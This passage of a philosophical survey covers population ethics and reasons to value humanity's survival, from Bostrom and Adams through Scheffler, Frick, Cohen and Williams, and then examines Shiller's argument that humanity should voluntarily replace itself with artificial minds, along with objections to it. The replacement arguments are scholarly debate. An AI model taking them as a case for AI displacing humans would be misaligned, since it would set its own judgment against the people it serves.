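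The project includes science and philosophy, the arts, the search for a more just and peaceful society, and particular cultural traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity". It also includes people's interest in their children and grandchildren, and their hope that those grandchildren will have grandchildren too. Adams thought we owe this project some loyalty, and also a respect that even visitors from another planet would owe it if they understood it.

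An existential catastrophe would end the project or drastically limit it, so Adams's view gives a reason to prevent one. Bostrom claims only a strong prima facie reason, meaning one that other considerations could outweigh. This reason does not grow stronger with the number of future people, so a project with ten trillion participants is not a thousand times more worthwhile than one with ten billion. Two music lovers can be equally devoted to the survival of music even if one expects a million more concerts and the other expects a billion. The view therefore does not imply that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

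Adams also cares about different things from Bostrom, though both think extinction would be terrible. He compares the shape of human history to the shape of a person's life, and holds that humanity's connection with its past matters in addition to the quality of life at any one time. Posthumans who grew up with human traditions and developed them further could carry on the project, but machines that displaced humanity and had no interest in its history could not, even if they were happier than any human. A society that kept its arts and inquiries alive for a billion years without reaching technological maturity would have much less to regret on Adams's view than on Bostrom's.

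Bostrom mentions several other sources of support more briefly:

- An existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences. This is true, but so would other disasters, and on this view possible people who never exist have no preferences to frustrate.
- Informed democratic deliberation would probably favour reducing existential risk. He presents this as a plausible assumption. The survey by Coleman and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, since training Americans to multiply probabilities by stakes did not make them rank extinction risk any higher.
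- We may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. This gives each generation a reason not to be the last, but people can also have duties to the poor or to their own children, and the argument does not rank them.
- If God created the world and humanity, destroying them would be an offence. Believers might give this great weight, although it condemns destroying humanity more clearly than it requires putting all one's efforts into averting other dangers.
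- If a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong too. One can accept this entirely because of the victims, without counting the people who would never be born.

Not all moral philosophers think it matters much when humanity goes extinct. Bostrom cites James Lenman, who argued that the timing is largely a matter of indifference, provided that it is not too soon.

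These outlooks support the view that reducing existential risk is important, but not that it is the priority, and Bostrom worded his conclusion accordingly. In 2013 he called reducing existential risk a dominant priority in many aggregative consequentialist theories and "a very important concern in many other moral theories". A 2011 version had the bolder title *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*.

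Arguing from importance to priority through moral uncertainty assumes that moral theories measure value on a common scale. On that assumption, someone who gives the simple aggregative theory only a 1 per cent chance of being correct could multiply the 100 million expected lives by 1 per cent and still have a million lives for each millionth of a percentage point of risk reduced. But Adams's loyalty is not measured in lives, and if one compares theories by their numbers, the theory with the largest numbers will nearly always determine the conclusion, however unlikely that theory is.

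A more modest case for priority depends on how little other people are doing. In 2002, Bostrom complained that there was more scholarly work on the life habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. He thought a million dollars would make a vast difference to research on these risks but almost none to world peace. Someone who considered existential risk only one of several great problems could therefore have had good reason to fund work on it first, though less reason as others began to fund it.

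## Other reasons to want humanity to survive, 2002 to 2020

Bostrom found support in Adams, who valued humanity's survival out of loyalty to a shared project rather than by counting lives. From 2002 onwards, several other philosophers developed reasons for wanting humanity to survive that do not rely on adding up future happiness. These reasons can persuade someone who agrees with Narveson that there is no duty to create happy people. For many of them, it also matters who lives in the future, whereas on the total view only the amount of welfare matters.

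### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Any such account has to answer a challenge from the philosopher James Lenman. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, takes for granted that humanity will die out eventually and asks whether it matters when. He argues that it does not matter from an impersonal standpoint, meaning one that belongs to no particular generation. His case has three main premises:

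- A larger number of people is not better merely because it is larger.
- The last generation may suffer badly, but there will be a last generation whenever the end comes. Postponing extinction moves this suffering to other people and does not remove it.
- Human history has no natural shape, as a story does, that an early end would spoil.

An analogy with space makes the conclusion seem less strange. Few people regret that there are no humans on the planets of other stars. If the absence of humans from a region of space is not a loss, we need an argument for why their absence from a period of time would be.

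Supporters of the total view reject the first premise, but one can also resist the conclusion without counting people. Jonathan Bennett suggested that early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops this idea as an alternative to the view that extinction is bad because of the welfare it prevents. Lenman could answer that humanity will have unfinished business whenever it ends. That is probably true, but some endings would leave more undone than others. An end just before scientists understood how life began would be worse in this respect than one just after, even if history as a whole has no plot. The second premise also has an exception, because a later end could be gentler than an earlier one.

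Lenman still thinks people have reasons to care whether humanity survives, but these reasons depend on their own place in time. One is the ordinary wish to have successors to whom they can leave what they value. Other considerations can override this wish, and people should give it up if their children could expect terrible lives. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds Lenman's argument about the impersonal standpoint convincing. Stoner, in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, replies to advocates of Mars colonies, who often claim a duty to make the species last as long as possible. He argues that someone can prefer earlier extinction without being incoherent or hating humanity.

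### What living people need from the future

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, gave the fullest account of reasons that depend on one's place in time. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a second scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile and the species will end when the people now alive have died of old age.

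Scheffler conjectures that in both cases many people would lose confidence in the worth of what they do. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone. He suspects that this loss of confidence would extend to activities without a distant goal, such as making art or taking part in a tradition. In the infertility scenario nobody dies early, so grief for children and friends cannot explain the reaction.

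He notes that most people carry on with confidence even though they know that they and everyone they love will die. He concludes that if they would lose that confidence on learning that no strangers would come after them, then in this respect the existence of those strangers matters more to them than their own survival. His later book, *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), adds reasons to want humanity to survive based on love for humanity, reciprocity between generations, and valuing, since part of valuing something is wanting it to last.

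Trisel had already rejected the claim that life would be pointless without posterity. He thinks people who believe this judge their efforts by unreasonable standards, and that what people do can be significant however long humanity lasts. A nurse who relieves someone's pain this afternoon has done something worthwhile even if the world ends next year. Scheffler can accept this example because his conjecture concerns many activities, not all. But it is still a conjecture, and the surveys by Schubert and colleagues and by Coleman and colleagues don't test it. They asked how bad people think extinction would be, not whether people would go on caring about their work.

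Susan Wolf raised a harder problem in a reply printed in Scheffler's book. In the film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. Most people find this silly. But if it is unreasonable to despair because humanity will end eventually, it is not obvious why it is reasonable to despair because it will end soon. A defender of Scheffler can say that the date matters to particular projects. The cancer researcher needs there to be patients in fifty years, but not in a billion. This is a good answer, but it only gives people a reason to want humanity to last for centuries or perhaps millennia, and adds very little for the vast periods in Bostrom's estimates.

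Another objection is that nobody would lose confidence in anything if extinction came without warning. Scheffler answers that people care about more than their own experience. The researcher wants patients to recover and would not be satisfied with a false belief that they will. In a sudden extinction, her work would have failed even though she never found out.

### Humanity as something worth keeping

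Unlike Scheffler, who starts from what living people value, Johann Frick starts from the value of humanity itself. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which Frick favours, is that humanity has final value, as great works of art and wonders of nature do, and that trying to sustain it is the appropriate response.

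Someone who values the Welsh language wants people to keep speaking it, but need not want as many speakers as possible. On Frick's view, people similarly have reason to ensure there is a next generation, but no reason to make it as large as possible or to create anyone for that person's own benefit. He can therefore accept the intuition that creating happy people is neutral and still regard extinction as a great loss.

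Neutrality has a difficulty that John Broome calls "greediness", because a neutral addition of people can swallow up a harm. Suppose a policy makes existing people slightly worse off and also causes many new people to exist. If adding people makes two outcomes incomparable, the policy may be neither better nor worse than doing nothing, although it harms some people and benefits nobody who would have existed anyway. In the same way, the absence of future people could keep the deaths of everyone alive from making extinction worse than survival. Frick discusses this objection in the article. Someone who gives humanity final value at least has a further reason against extinction that does not depend on how neutrality ranks populations.

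Frick distinguishes humanity from a supply of human beings. He imagines a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species survives, but without a sense of history, cultural traditions or relationships between parents and children. He thinks much of what is uniquely valuable about humanity would be lost as well. Finneron-Burns observes that many philosophers build some of their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it. This makes it easier to explain why humanity is valuable but harder to say when it has ended, since its end need not coincide with the last human death.

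Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that any value of this kind will conflict with the value of future people's welfare. Suppose humanity could either end after ten generations of excellent lives or last for a thousand generations of barely tolerable ones. If humanity's final value could justify the second choice, a great many people would live badly for the sake of their species. If it could never justify such a choice, it would matter only when welfare was not at stake.

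Frick could reply that values often conflict. A city may fund a museum although the same money would have paid for a clinic, and this does not show that art has no value of its own. He could also say that humanity is valuable only as long as people live decently. This condition would help accommodate an objection to the total view that Owen Clifton raises in a paper announced by Queen's University. A dystopia with enough people might contain more total happiness than a utopia, so the total cannot explain why losing a utopia would be terrible and losing a dystopia would not. But neither reply establishes how valuable humanity's survival is. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that even someone who is sure survival is good may need to know how good it is in order to compare preventing extinction with other priorities.

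The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a more general attitude of the same kind in *Rescuing Conservatism*, which appeared after his death in 2009. Cohen was a socialist and did not think that unjust institutions deserve protection, but he argued that we have reason to keep existing valuable things beyond the amount of value they contain. Suppose a museum could destroy a fine painting and get a slightly finer one in exchange. Someone who cared only about the total amount of beauty would accept. Cohen thought this would be a mistake, because we should cherish the particular painting and not just its beauty. He also recognised a more personal kind of valuing, such as treasuring a worn pencil eraser because of its part in one's life.

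Cohen describes a bias in favour of keeping existing valuable things, which a large enough improvement can overcome. Applied to humanity, this bias would mean that successors have to be much better than humans before replacing humans could be justified.

The obvious objection comes from Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. If posthumans already existed, then under Cohen's principle we should keep them rather than exchange them for humans, so the principle seems to favour whatever came first. Cohen could accept this. Parents also love the child they happen to have, and most people don't think this makes their love irrational. But humanity is less like a painting than like a city, which survives while its inhabitants gradually rebuild it. It is unclear whether his principle rules out a slow transformation, because each generation could be keeping what it had received while making small changes.

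### What people could object to

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, asks what makes it wrong to cause extinction, which is different from asking why extinction would be a loss. She answers from Scanlon's contractualism, which judges acts by the principles people could reasonably reject. A person can reject a principle only because of what it would mean for someone, and not because it would make the universe poorer. She considers four reasons against extinction:

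1. Millions of possible people would never live.
2. Reason and civilisation would disappear.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die early.
4. Many of them would also suffer mentally, for instance from the despair Scheffler describes.

She accepts only the third and fourth, because people who never exist cannot object to anything, and the loss of civilisation counts only through its effects on particular people. Killing everyone in their sleep would still be wrong, because it would take away lives people had reason to want to continue. But if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody despaired, nothing would be wrong under contractualism.

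In a mixed case, one would have to compare people's objections. Suppose most people no longer want children, and the rest despair because the species is dying out. Their despair is a reason for subsidies, persuasion or research into artificial wombs. It would hardly justify forcing the others to become parents, because those forced would have a stronger objection.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that merely possible people have no claims, and argue that contractualists can accept that existence can benefit a person. Finneron-Burns can grant this without giving up her view. A woman may be glad that her parents had her, but if they had not, there would have been nobody to miss out on this benefit or to complain.

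More generally, Scanlon's theory covers only what people owe to each other, not everything that matters. Someone could therefore agree with Finneron-Burns that voluntary extinction would wrong nobody and also agree with Frick that it would be a terrible waste.

### Debts to the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), argue that humanity would wrong its forebears if it unanimously decided to die out. Earlier generations gave up their lives, health and livelihoods for the good of posterity, and extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Even someone who believes that an act is wrong only if it wrongs a particular person may therefore have a reason to object to extinction.

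Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Michael, a stranger, gives Jeff part of his liver, although he has no duty to do so and it shortens his life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Most people would say that Jeff wronged Michael by wasting the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard argue more generally that if someone makes a great sacrifice beyond what duty requires, reasonably expecting it to enable another person to achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs them by failing to promote that good.

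Finneron-Burns disputes this in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She argues that a beneficiary can betray someone's trust only if the two had an agreement, and the living have no agreement with the dead. If I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education, they do not betray me by spending it on a new kitchen. She also thinks it is unclear whether realising the benefits of a sacrifice requires humanity to continue for another century or for as long as it possibly can.

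Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust, but may be justified in doing so. The giver expected them to respond to moral reasons, and that expectation doesn't require an agreement. The gift gives the neighbours a reason to pay for the education, but they may be permitted to act against that reason if they badly need a change in their lives. In reply to the second objection, Kaczmarek and Beard say that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so they don't need to specify when humanity has done enough. Whether the reason amounts to an obligation depends partly on how much people would have to sacrifice to act on it. They accept that the dead cannot oblige anyone to make a greater sacrifice than the dead made themselves.

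Finneron-Burns also objected that they assume existence can benefit people. They admit this but say they never claimed that this benefit gives anyone a moral reason to create people. In their view, the reason comes from the people who made the sacrifices. They add that, because of the non-identity problem, preventing a nuclear war during the Cold War did not make many of the people born since then better off, yet it seems right for those people to be grateful to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders during a false alarm.

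I'd the dead asked for less, the debt might already be paid.

Many people made sacrifices for nearer aims than the survival of the species. A partisan who died to free her town did so for her neighbours and their children, who have perhaps already received most of what she died for. The argument works best for people who acted for distant generations, such as those who tried to prevent nuclear war.

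### The human prejudice

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2006) defends loyalty to humans directly. He holds that human beings are important from a human point of view, and denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which they are either important or unimportant. People who give humans special treatment therefore need not claim that humans matter more in some absolute sense, only that they are "more important to us". For example, when we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help before asking about their abilities.

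Critics such as Peter Singer call this speciesism. They argue that "it's a human being" is no better a reason than "he's white", since both amount to saying "he's one of us". Williams answers that the two attitudes work differently. Racists have seldom treated race by itself as a reason. Some discriminated without saying why. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of black people, which helped to keep an unjust system going. People who favour humans do so openly, for instance when they speak of human rights, and they don't usually support this with further claims. They could mention language or culture, but Williams thinks that saying it is simply better for these to flourish than for insects to do so would be another appeal to absolute importance.

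He admits that the attitude could still be a prejudice despite this difference. A critic could say that the prejudice is so deep that people cannot even produce bad reasons for it. He also notes that humans have only other humans to justify themselves to, since animals will never speak for themselves as oppressed groups eventually do. An artificial mind or an enhanced human could ask for a justification, so this part of his answer would not apply to them.

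Hettinger's teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* put the main objection well. Someone who says that humans do not matter more is also speaking from a human point of view, and need not believe in a cosmic one. That leaves open which group loyalties are acceptable, since people feel loyal to races and nations as well as to friends. Williams replies that his critics are in no better position. They replace being human with rationality or self-awareness, but if they value these only because people care about them, people care about being human too. This puts the two sides on an equal footing but does not show that loyalty to humans is right.

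Williams tests this loyalty with a story about aliens who are wiser and better than humans and conclude that the universe would improve if they removed humans or their prejudices. He thinks the remaining question is "Which side are you on?" and compares resistance to a people's defence of its culture against a group that wants to absorb it. He knew how much lying and violence such loyalties have produced. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) objects that truly moral aliens would leave another moral species alone. This is a reason to doubt that invaders are moral, but not to doubt successors who do nothing worse than offer humans a peaceful way out.

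The replies to Williams come close to arguing about whether humanity should be replaced. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) quotes Singer's answer that we should side with whoever does what is right, even in the fantastical case where removing humanity is the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu allows people to resist removal out of self-interest, but he thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Grau objects that self-interest doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether impartial morality permits resistance.

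Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon, and expects that we would not much mind. Grau agrees, but thinks this is because "human" in its everyday sense never referred to chemistry. The silicon people would be human in that sense because they share our way of life. This defends Williams well, but it also makes his view less of an obstacle to successors, because silicon descendants who grew up among humans might count as human too.

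The loyalty to humanity that Williams defended also has less authority than a duty. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. Loyalty therefore gives no reason to resist replacement to people who feel no attachment to humanity and would feel none after reflection. Later opponents of replacement by AI who appeal to a preference for humans face the same limit.

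### What a successor would have to inherit

The table shows whether each reason for wanting humanity to survive would still be satisfied if humanity ended and successors took its place, and what the successors would need to have received. "Newcomers" are conscious artificial minds with excellent lives who know human history but do not continue any human tradition.

| Account | What a successor must inherit | Would newcomers be enough? | Whose answer |
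|---|---|---|---|
| Lenman: the wish to leave something behind | Things that people now alive value | No | Inferred |
| Scheffler | Current projects and traditions, and for some projects human beneficiaries | Only for some projects | Inferred |
| Frick | A sense of history, traditions and ties between generations | No | The list is Frick's; its use for successors is inferred |
| Cohen | Enough continuity to remain the same valuable thing | No, unless they were very much better | Inferred |
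| Finneron-Burns on contractualism | Nothing, if the change harms nobody | Yes, if nobody has a reasonable objection | Inferred |
| Finneron-Burns on humanity's value | Human bodies, reason, culture and flourishing | No | Her own |
| Kaczmarek and Beard | The benefits that past sacrifices made possible | Perhaps | Inferred |
| Williams | Membership of the group that people call "us" | No | Loyalty to the species is his own; the rest is inferred |

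Only Finneron-Burns's definition strictly requires human biology. Williams speaks of loyalty to one's species, but in his summary of the lecture, reprinted in Man Without Qualities' *Bernard Williams* (2013), he proposed to consider "who might belong with 'us'", which leaves room for others. Agar's view that some goods are valuable only to a particular kind of being gives biology more weight, but the case of humans who can no longer interbreed suggests that a shared way of life may matter more than shared genes.

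Most of these accounts require more than memory. In Frick's example, generations that vanish without trace lose their history, but giving them a library would not restore the relationships between parents and children. The archive that Moravec expected his machines to keep would not preserve such relationships either. Biological descent is not obviously necessary. An adopted child can carry on a family's traditions, and an artificial mind that grew up within a human culture might carry on that culture's traditions.

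Scheffler's scenario becomes a useful test if you instead learn that successors will peacefully replace everyone thirty days after your death. A mathematician might be content if the successors went on proving theorems. A childhood leukaemia researcher's work would have no patients left to help, however brilliant the successors were. A church choir singer might want to know whether the successors would care about the music. People could react differently to the same replacement, depending on what they had spent their lives doing.

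Kaczmarek and Beard say that a sacrifice gives people reason to make the most of it, and that this reason doesn't come from the wishes of the person who made it. If so, it may not matter that a soldier who died for her grandchildren never thought of artificial minds. Successors who owed their existence to her sacrifice, and whose lives were far better than human ones, could make it more worthwhile than her own descendants would. Readers who find this hard to believe may think that her wishes do matter.

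Even where newcomers fail the test, the reason for keeping humanity must be weighed against the good of the successors' lives. In the invented example of outcomes H and S, successors have a welfare of 80 and humans have 50. If there are equal numbers of each, someone who adds up welfare but also gives existing humanity a Cohen-style premium would keep humanity only if the premium were more than 60 per cent. If there are four times as many successors, humanity's value would have to be multiplied by more than 6.4. Cohen and Frick do not say how large the premium should be.

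## The argument for replacing humanity on purpose, 2017 to 2026

In a debate about loyalty to humans, Julian Savulescu suggested in passing that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) develops this idea into a full argument. Shiller holds that once people can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives, and who use resources more efficiently, humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. Unlike Moravec, who expected competition to displace humans and looked for reasons to welcome it, Shiller thinks people should choose replacement even if nothing forces it on them.

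### How Shiller reaches his conclusion

One can set out the argument as five premises:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way they wish.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out humanity's faults, so these minds could have much better lives than humans.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
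4. Resources are finite, and would do more good supporting artificial creatures than supporting humans.
5. Humanity can give way to them at a low cost to people who already exist.

Shiller takes the two premises about technology for granted. The creatures would have consciousness, emotion, creativity and free will (in whatever sense humans have it), among other morally relevant features, so they could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and appreciate a beautiful theorem. He admits that artificial consciousness is the most controversial part, and defends it only briefly in a note. He argues there that neurons control what people do and engineers are getting better at copying what neurons do, so the right arrangement of artificial neurons should act as a human does. He traces humanity's faults to evolution, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive rather than traits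 that made them happy. People therefore age, want things they cannot have, give in to temptation and treat outsiders cruelly. Shiller sees no reason why every intelligent being must have these faults.

He calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle. Its last clause is meant to block the objection that replacement benefits nobody who would have existed anyway, which is a form of the non-identity problem. He argues for the principle from a parallel one about harm, rather than from a theory of value. This is the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which he expects many people to accept. It says that people should not improve their own lives by doing far greater harm to future generations, even if the choice changes who those generations are. For example, it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for profit and justify it by saying that the victims would not exist without the warming.

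Shiller then argues that it is hard to accept the duty not to harm while rejecting the duty to benefit. One might try to do so by distinguishing doing from allowing, on the grounds that polluters make the future worse while people who refuse to make sacrifices merely allow it to be worse. Shiller is skeptical of this distinction. He suspects that its appeal comes from the distinction between intending a result and foreseeing it, which is irrelevant here because neither principle mentions intentions.

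A ban on lowering people's well-being may be hard to separate from a requirement to raise it if every large choice brings different people into existence. No particular person's well-being would then go up or down, because the choice would be between a worse-off group and a better-off one. The ban could only forbid choosing the worse-off group, which seems to amount to requiring the choice of the better-off one. Shiller adds that nearly every policy with long-term effects will do some harm and some good, so hardly any would be permissible if only the harms counted.

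Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which he proposed in 2001, supports the same conclusion. It tells prospective parents to choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu was discussing medical choices in human reproduction, but Shiller sees no reason to consider only biological children. If an artificial child would have a better life, he thinks it is morally irrelevant that the child is made of silicon. Shiller could base most of his argument on Savulescu's principle, but he prefers his own because it covers every later generation as well as the next one. This makes the reason for replacement much stronger if the result is a lasting utopia.

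Shiller suggests that one generation could have artificial offspring instead of human ones, or that each human generation could be much smaller than the last. Nobody would have to commit suicide, and he does not defend forcing replacement on anyone. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", and leaves open whether it is an obligation. A right to reproductive autonomy may allow people to have natural children, and humanity may do nothing wrong by continuing. In another note, he calls it about as plausible that people should replace all animal life on Earth, which would also end wild animals' suffering.

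### What humans might add

Shiller has a reply to the objection that a life without weaknesses would be shallow. He grants that obstacles, and some chance of failing to overcome them, can make a life better. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had the right number of them, and nobody behaves as if they did. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency more later. Designers could also give artificial creatures whatever limitations improved their lives, including a fixed lifespan or bad luck in love. This is a good reply, although a creature might resent its designers if it learned that they had given it a gambling problem for its own good. Habermas expected similar resentment from children whose parents had chosen their genes.

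Another objection is that medicine could improve humans instead. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting afresh, because human bodies are difficult to repair, and genes and environment interact in such complicated ways that removing one fault may create another. This prediction could be wrong. He adds that even a perfected human would need food and space, and that farming already takes up a large part of the Earth's surface. If enhanced humans and artificial minds could have equally good lives, the case for replacement would depend entirely on this point about resources.

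Shiller also considers whether humans, like gorillas and blue whales, are worth keeping because they add to the variety of the world. He agrees that something would be lost if identical creatures took over the Earth, however happy they were. But he argues that humans differ from one another only within narrow limits, so the same resources could support a greater variety of artificial beings, and that humans have done great damage to natural diversity. He also suspects that it is unfair to create beings who are worse off just for variety. He concedes that a token number of humans could remain in small communities.

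This concession changes the conclusion more than he acknowledges. Eight million people would be a thousandth of the present population, so if they used resources in proportion to their numbers, 99.9 per cent of what humanity now uses would be available for artificial creatures. The argument would still support a drastic reduction in the human population, but not extinction. Frick thinks humanity has final value but need not be as large as possible, so he might have little to object to if the remaining communities kept humanity's traditions alive.

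To insist on extinction, Shiller would have to rely on his point about fairness, which is weak. A person born in one of these communities could not have been an artificial creature instead, so it is hard to say whom the arrangement treats unfairly. Balistreri's *Why Should We Build Artificial People?* (2024) discusses "reserves" of this kind, on Earth or on other planets, from which humans would exclude intelligent machines. He thinks they would suit traditional ways of living, but their inhabitants might lose the benefits of working with the machines.

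### From avoiding harm to doing good

Shiller assumes that if a choice cannot harm particular future people, the only way to judge it is to compare better-off groups with worse-off ones. But people could have a duty to leave whoever comes next the conditions for a good life, without having to make those lives as good as possible. Ruining the climate would violate that duty, but having ordinary human children who could expect to live well would not.

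Balistreri defends a similar threshold for parents. He adopts the principle of parental responsibility from the philosophers Bonnie Steinbock and Ron McClamrock, and takes it to require that parents try to ensure a good life for any child they have, though not the best possible one. He considers procreative beneficence too demanding because it asks parents to set their own interests aside, and adds that frustrated parents are less able to look after their children.

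He also claims that procreative beneficence leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. This seems to be a mistake, because the principle is about which child to have, not how many. As *Population ethics meets genetic enhancement* points out, someone can be indifferent about adding happy lives and still prefer that any life they add be a happier one. Shiller's argument can therefore appeal to people who reject the total view, since they may still think that any future people should be the ones with better lives.

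Even with a threshold, responsible parents might sometimes have to prefer an artificial child to a human one. Balistreri worries that if artificial persons became better at nearly everything, they would take over the most important roles in society, and humans could no longer expect satisfying lives. But in that case the artificial persons would have created the disadvantage that justified having more of them, which is a reason to think carefully before creating the first ones.

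Shiller's point about mixed effects is also too weak for his argument. It shows that benefits must be able to offset harms. Benefits can do this, and so make a policy permissible, without giving anyone a reason to pursue them for their own sake, as with the asymmetry about having children.

Still, it would be strange to deny any such reason. If everyone alive could double the welfare of people in 2200 by giving up one holiday, most of us would think that counted in favour of doing it. Shiller claims no more than this and does not say that replacement is an obligation. A weak reason is enough for him if replacement requires very little sacrifice from existing people.

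### What replacement would cost the living

Shiller argues that the last humans need not feel despair or loneliness, because they would have their artificial progeny for company. Danaher (2018), in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, supports this claim further. He starts from Scheffler's infertility scenario, in which people despair over the loss of strangers, and concludes that they need those who come later to have similar values and projects and be willing to build on existing knowledge and traditions, but not to be genetically related to them. Artificial offspring could meet this need, and might do so better than human offspring because they would be less vulnerable to disease and so less likely to lose what they had inherited.

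Danaher argues that creating artificial offspring would benefit people alive now, so it would hardly be a sacrifice. But in the infertility scenario all future people disappear at once, so people's despair at it does not show whether they would be content with successors who were merely human-like. Danaher's argument also does not require humans to disappear, and he suggests that human and artificial offspring could exist side by side. The artificial offspring he describes must care about many of the things we care about, whereas Shiller's designers would be free to change human motives wherever this made for a better life. The last humans could take less comfort in successors whose motives differed more from their own.

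Replacement would also have drawbacks for people who want children. Balistreri expects that most of them would still prefer a genetically related child. An artificial child might be self-sufficient from birth and more intelligent than its parents, so it would not need to bond with them. He suggests that such children could grow up gradually, in a series of increasingly adult devices. Artificial children would also have the rights of persons, which removes the usual motive for building robots, to have them work for us.

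The size of this loss depends on how quickly births decline. If everyone stopped having children at once, everybody who wanted a child would lose the chance. If couples had one child on average, many people in each generation could still be parents, but each generation would be half the size of the one before. Eight billion people would then dwindle to one in 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Three halvings would free seven-eighths of the resources humanity now uses, so most of the benefit would come early and the last steps towards extinction would add almost nothing.

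There are also the costs of transition. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, considers whether humanity as a whole has a duty like the one Savulescu gives to parents. It would be a duty to enhance humans genetically until a much better-off species replaced them. He rejects this duty for three reasons:

- Large parts of humanity would refuse to take part. Humans and posthumans would probably live alongside each other, and one group might dominate or attack the other.
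- Earlier generations would pay for benefits that might never arrive. An asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway.
- Nobody knows what posthumans would value, so people might sacrifice a great deal for a utopia that its inhabitants did not want.

The risks of conflict and wasted sacrifice also apply to Shiller's proposal. Because of the danger of conflict, Balistreri concludes that people may have to prevent intelligent machines from becoming persons if they cannot shape the machines' values through education.

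Ignorance of what successors would value is less of a problem for Shiller, because the creatures he proposes would enjoy goods that humans already understand. They would have love, art and mathematics without arthritis or racism, and most people can see why that would be an improvement. This helps him answer *Why Should We Become Posthuman* (Vaccari, 2019), which argues that no standard for calling posthuman lives better is universal enough, and concludes that posthumanity is an unintelligible idea with no moral force.

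### Free choices and room for everyone

Because Shiller leaves people free to have children, his proposal would probably not lead to extinction. Suppose 99 per cent of people choose artificial offspring, while the other one per cent, 80 million people, and their descendants have enough children to grow in number by a quarter each generation. There would be eight billion humans again after 21 generations. Extinction would require practically everyone in every generation to agree, or some form of compulsion, which Shiller does not defend.

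He can answer that he is describing what would be good for the species to do, not predicting what it will do. But it is unclear who has a reason to do it. Rueda notes that such a duty would fall mainly on humanity itself. People may share other duties on that scale, such as limiting climate change, but humanity would destroy itself by fulfilling this one.

The premise about finite resources may not stay true either. If there is room for everyone, a human birth does not prevent an artificial one. Successors who settled the Virgo Supercluster could leave the Sun and its planets to humans and give up only one star in ten trillion. Anyone who wants future lives to be good, but not as numerous as possible, would then have no reason to prefer human extinction.

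On the total view, resources are scarce however many there are. By Bostrom's figures, each biological human uses resources that could support 10¹⁵ simulated minds. A strict maximiser would object to reserving even one solar system for humans. Shiller could use this argument to defend extinction even when resources are abundant, but he would then need the total view. He would lose the readers who accept his principle because it involves no claim about numbers.

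His own argument is about the Earth, where resources could remain scarce for a long time. But if the scarcity will eventually end, his argument supports a smaller human population in the meantime better than it supports irreversible extinction.

### Reading the argument backwards

Shiller remarks at the end that one may read his argument as a reductio, concluding that at least one of its assumptions is false because together they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. Suppose a reader is 99 per cent sure that humanity should not replace itself. If the argument is valid, she can be at most 1 per cent sure that all five premises are true. If the premises are also independent, she must give at least one of them a probability of no more than about 40 per cent. So she has to find a premise that she considers more likely false than true, rather than just dismiss the conclusion as repellent.

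Shiller suggests three ways out for her:

- She can hold that artificial minds are impossible, or that nobody could ever know whether someone had created one. He calls this very reasonable, especially the doubt about knowing, but warns that it leaves the moral question untouched. A better understanding of the mind might remove the doubt.
- She can hold that humans have some value that their creations could not have. Naturalness would qualify by definition, but he considers it ad hoc to treat it as a chief virtue.
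- She can hold that people owe future generations very little. He considers this an extreme view with few adherents.

His list omits the reasons that Williams and Cohen defended. Shiller treats attachment to one's species as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race, a view Williams disputed. Cohen's principle does not require humans to have any quality that successors would lack, so someone who accepts it can agree that Shiller has found a reason for replacement but deny that it outweighs the reason to preserve humanity.

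### Artificial heirs as insurance

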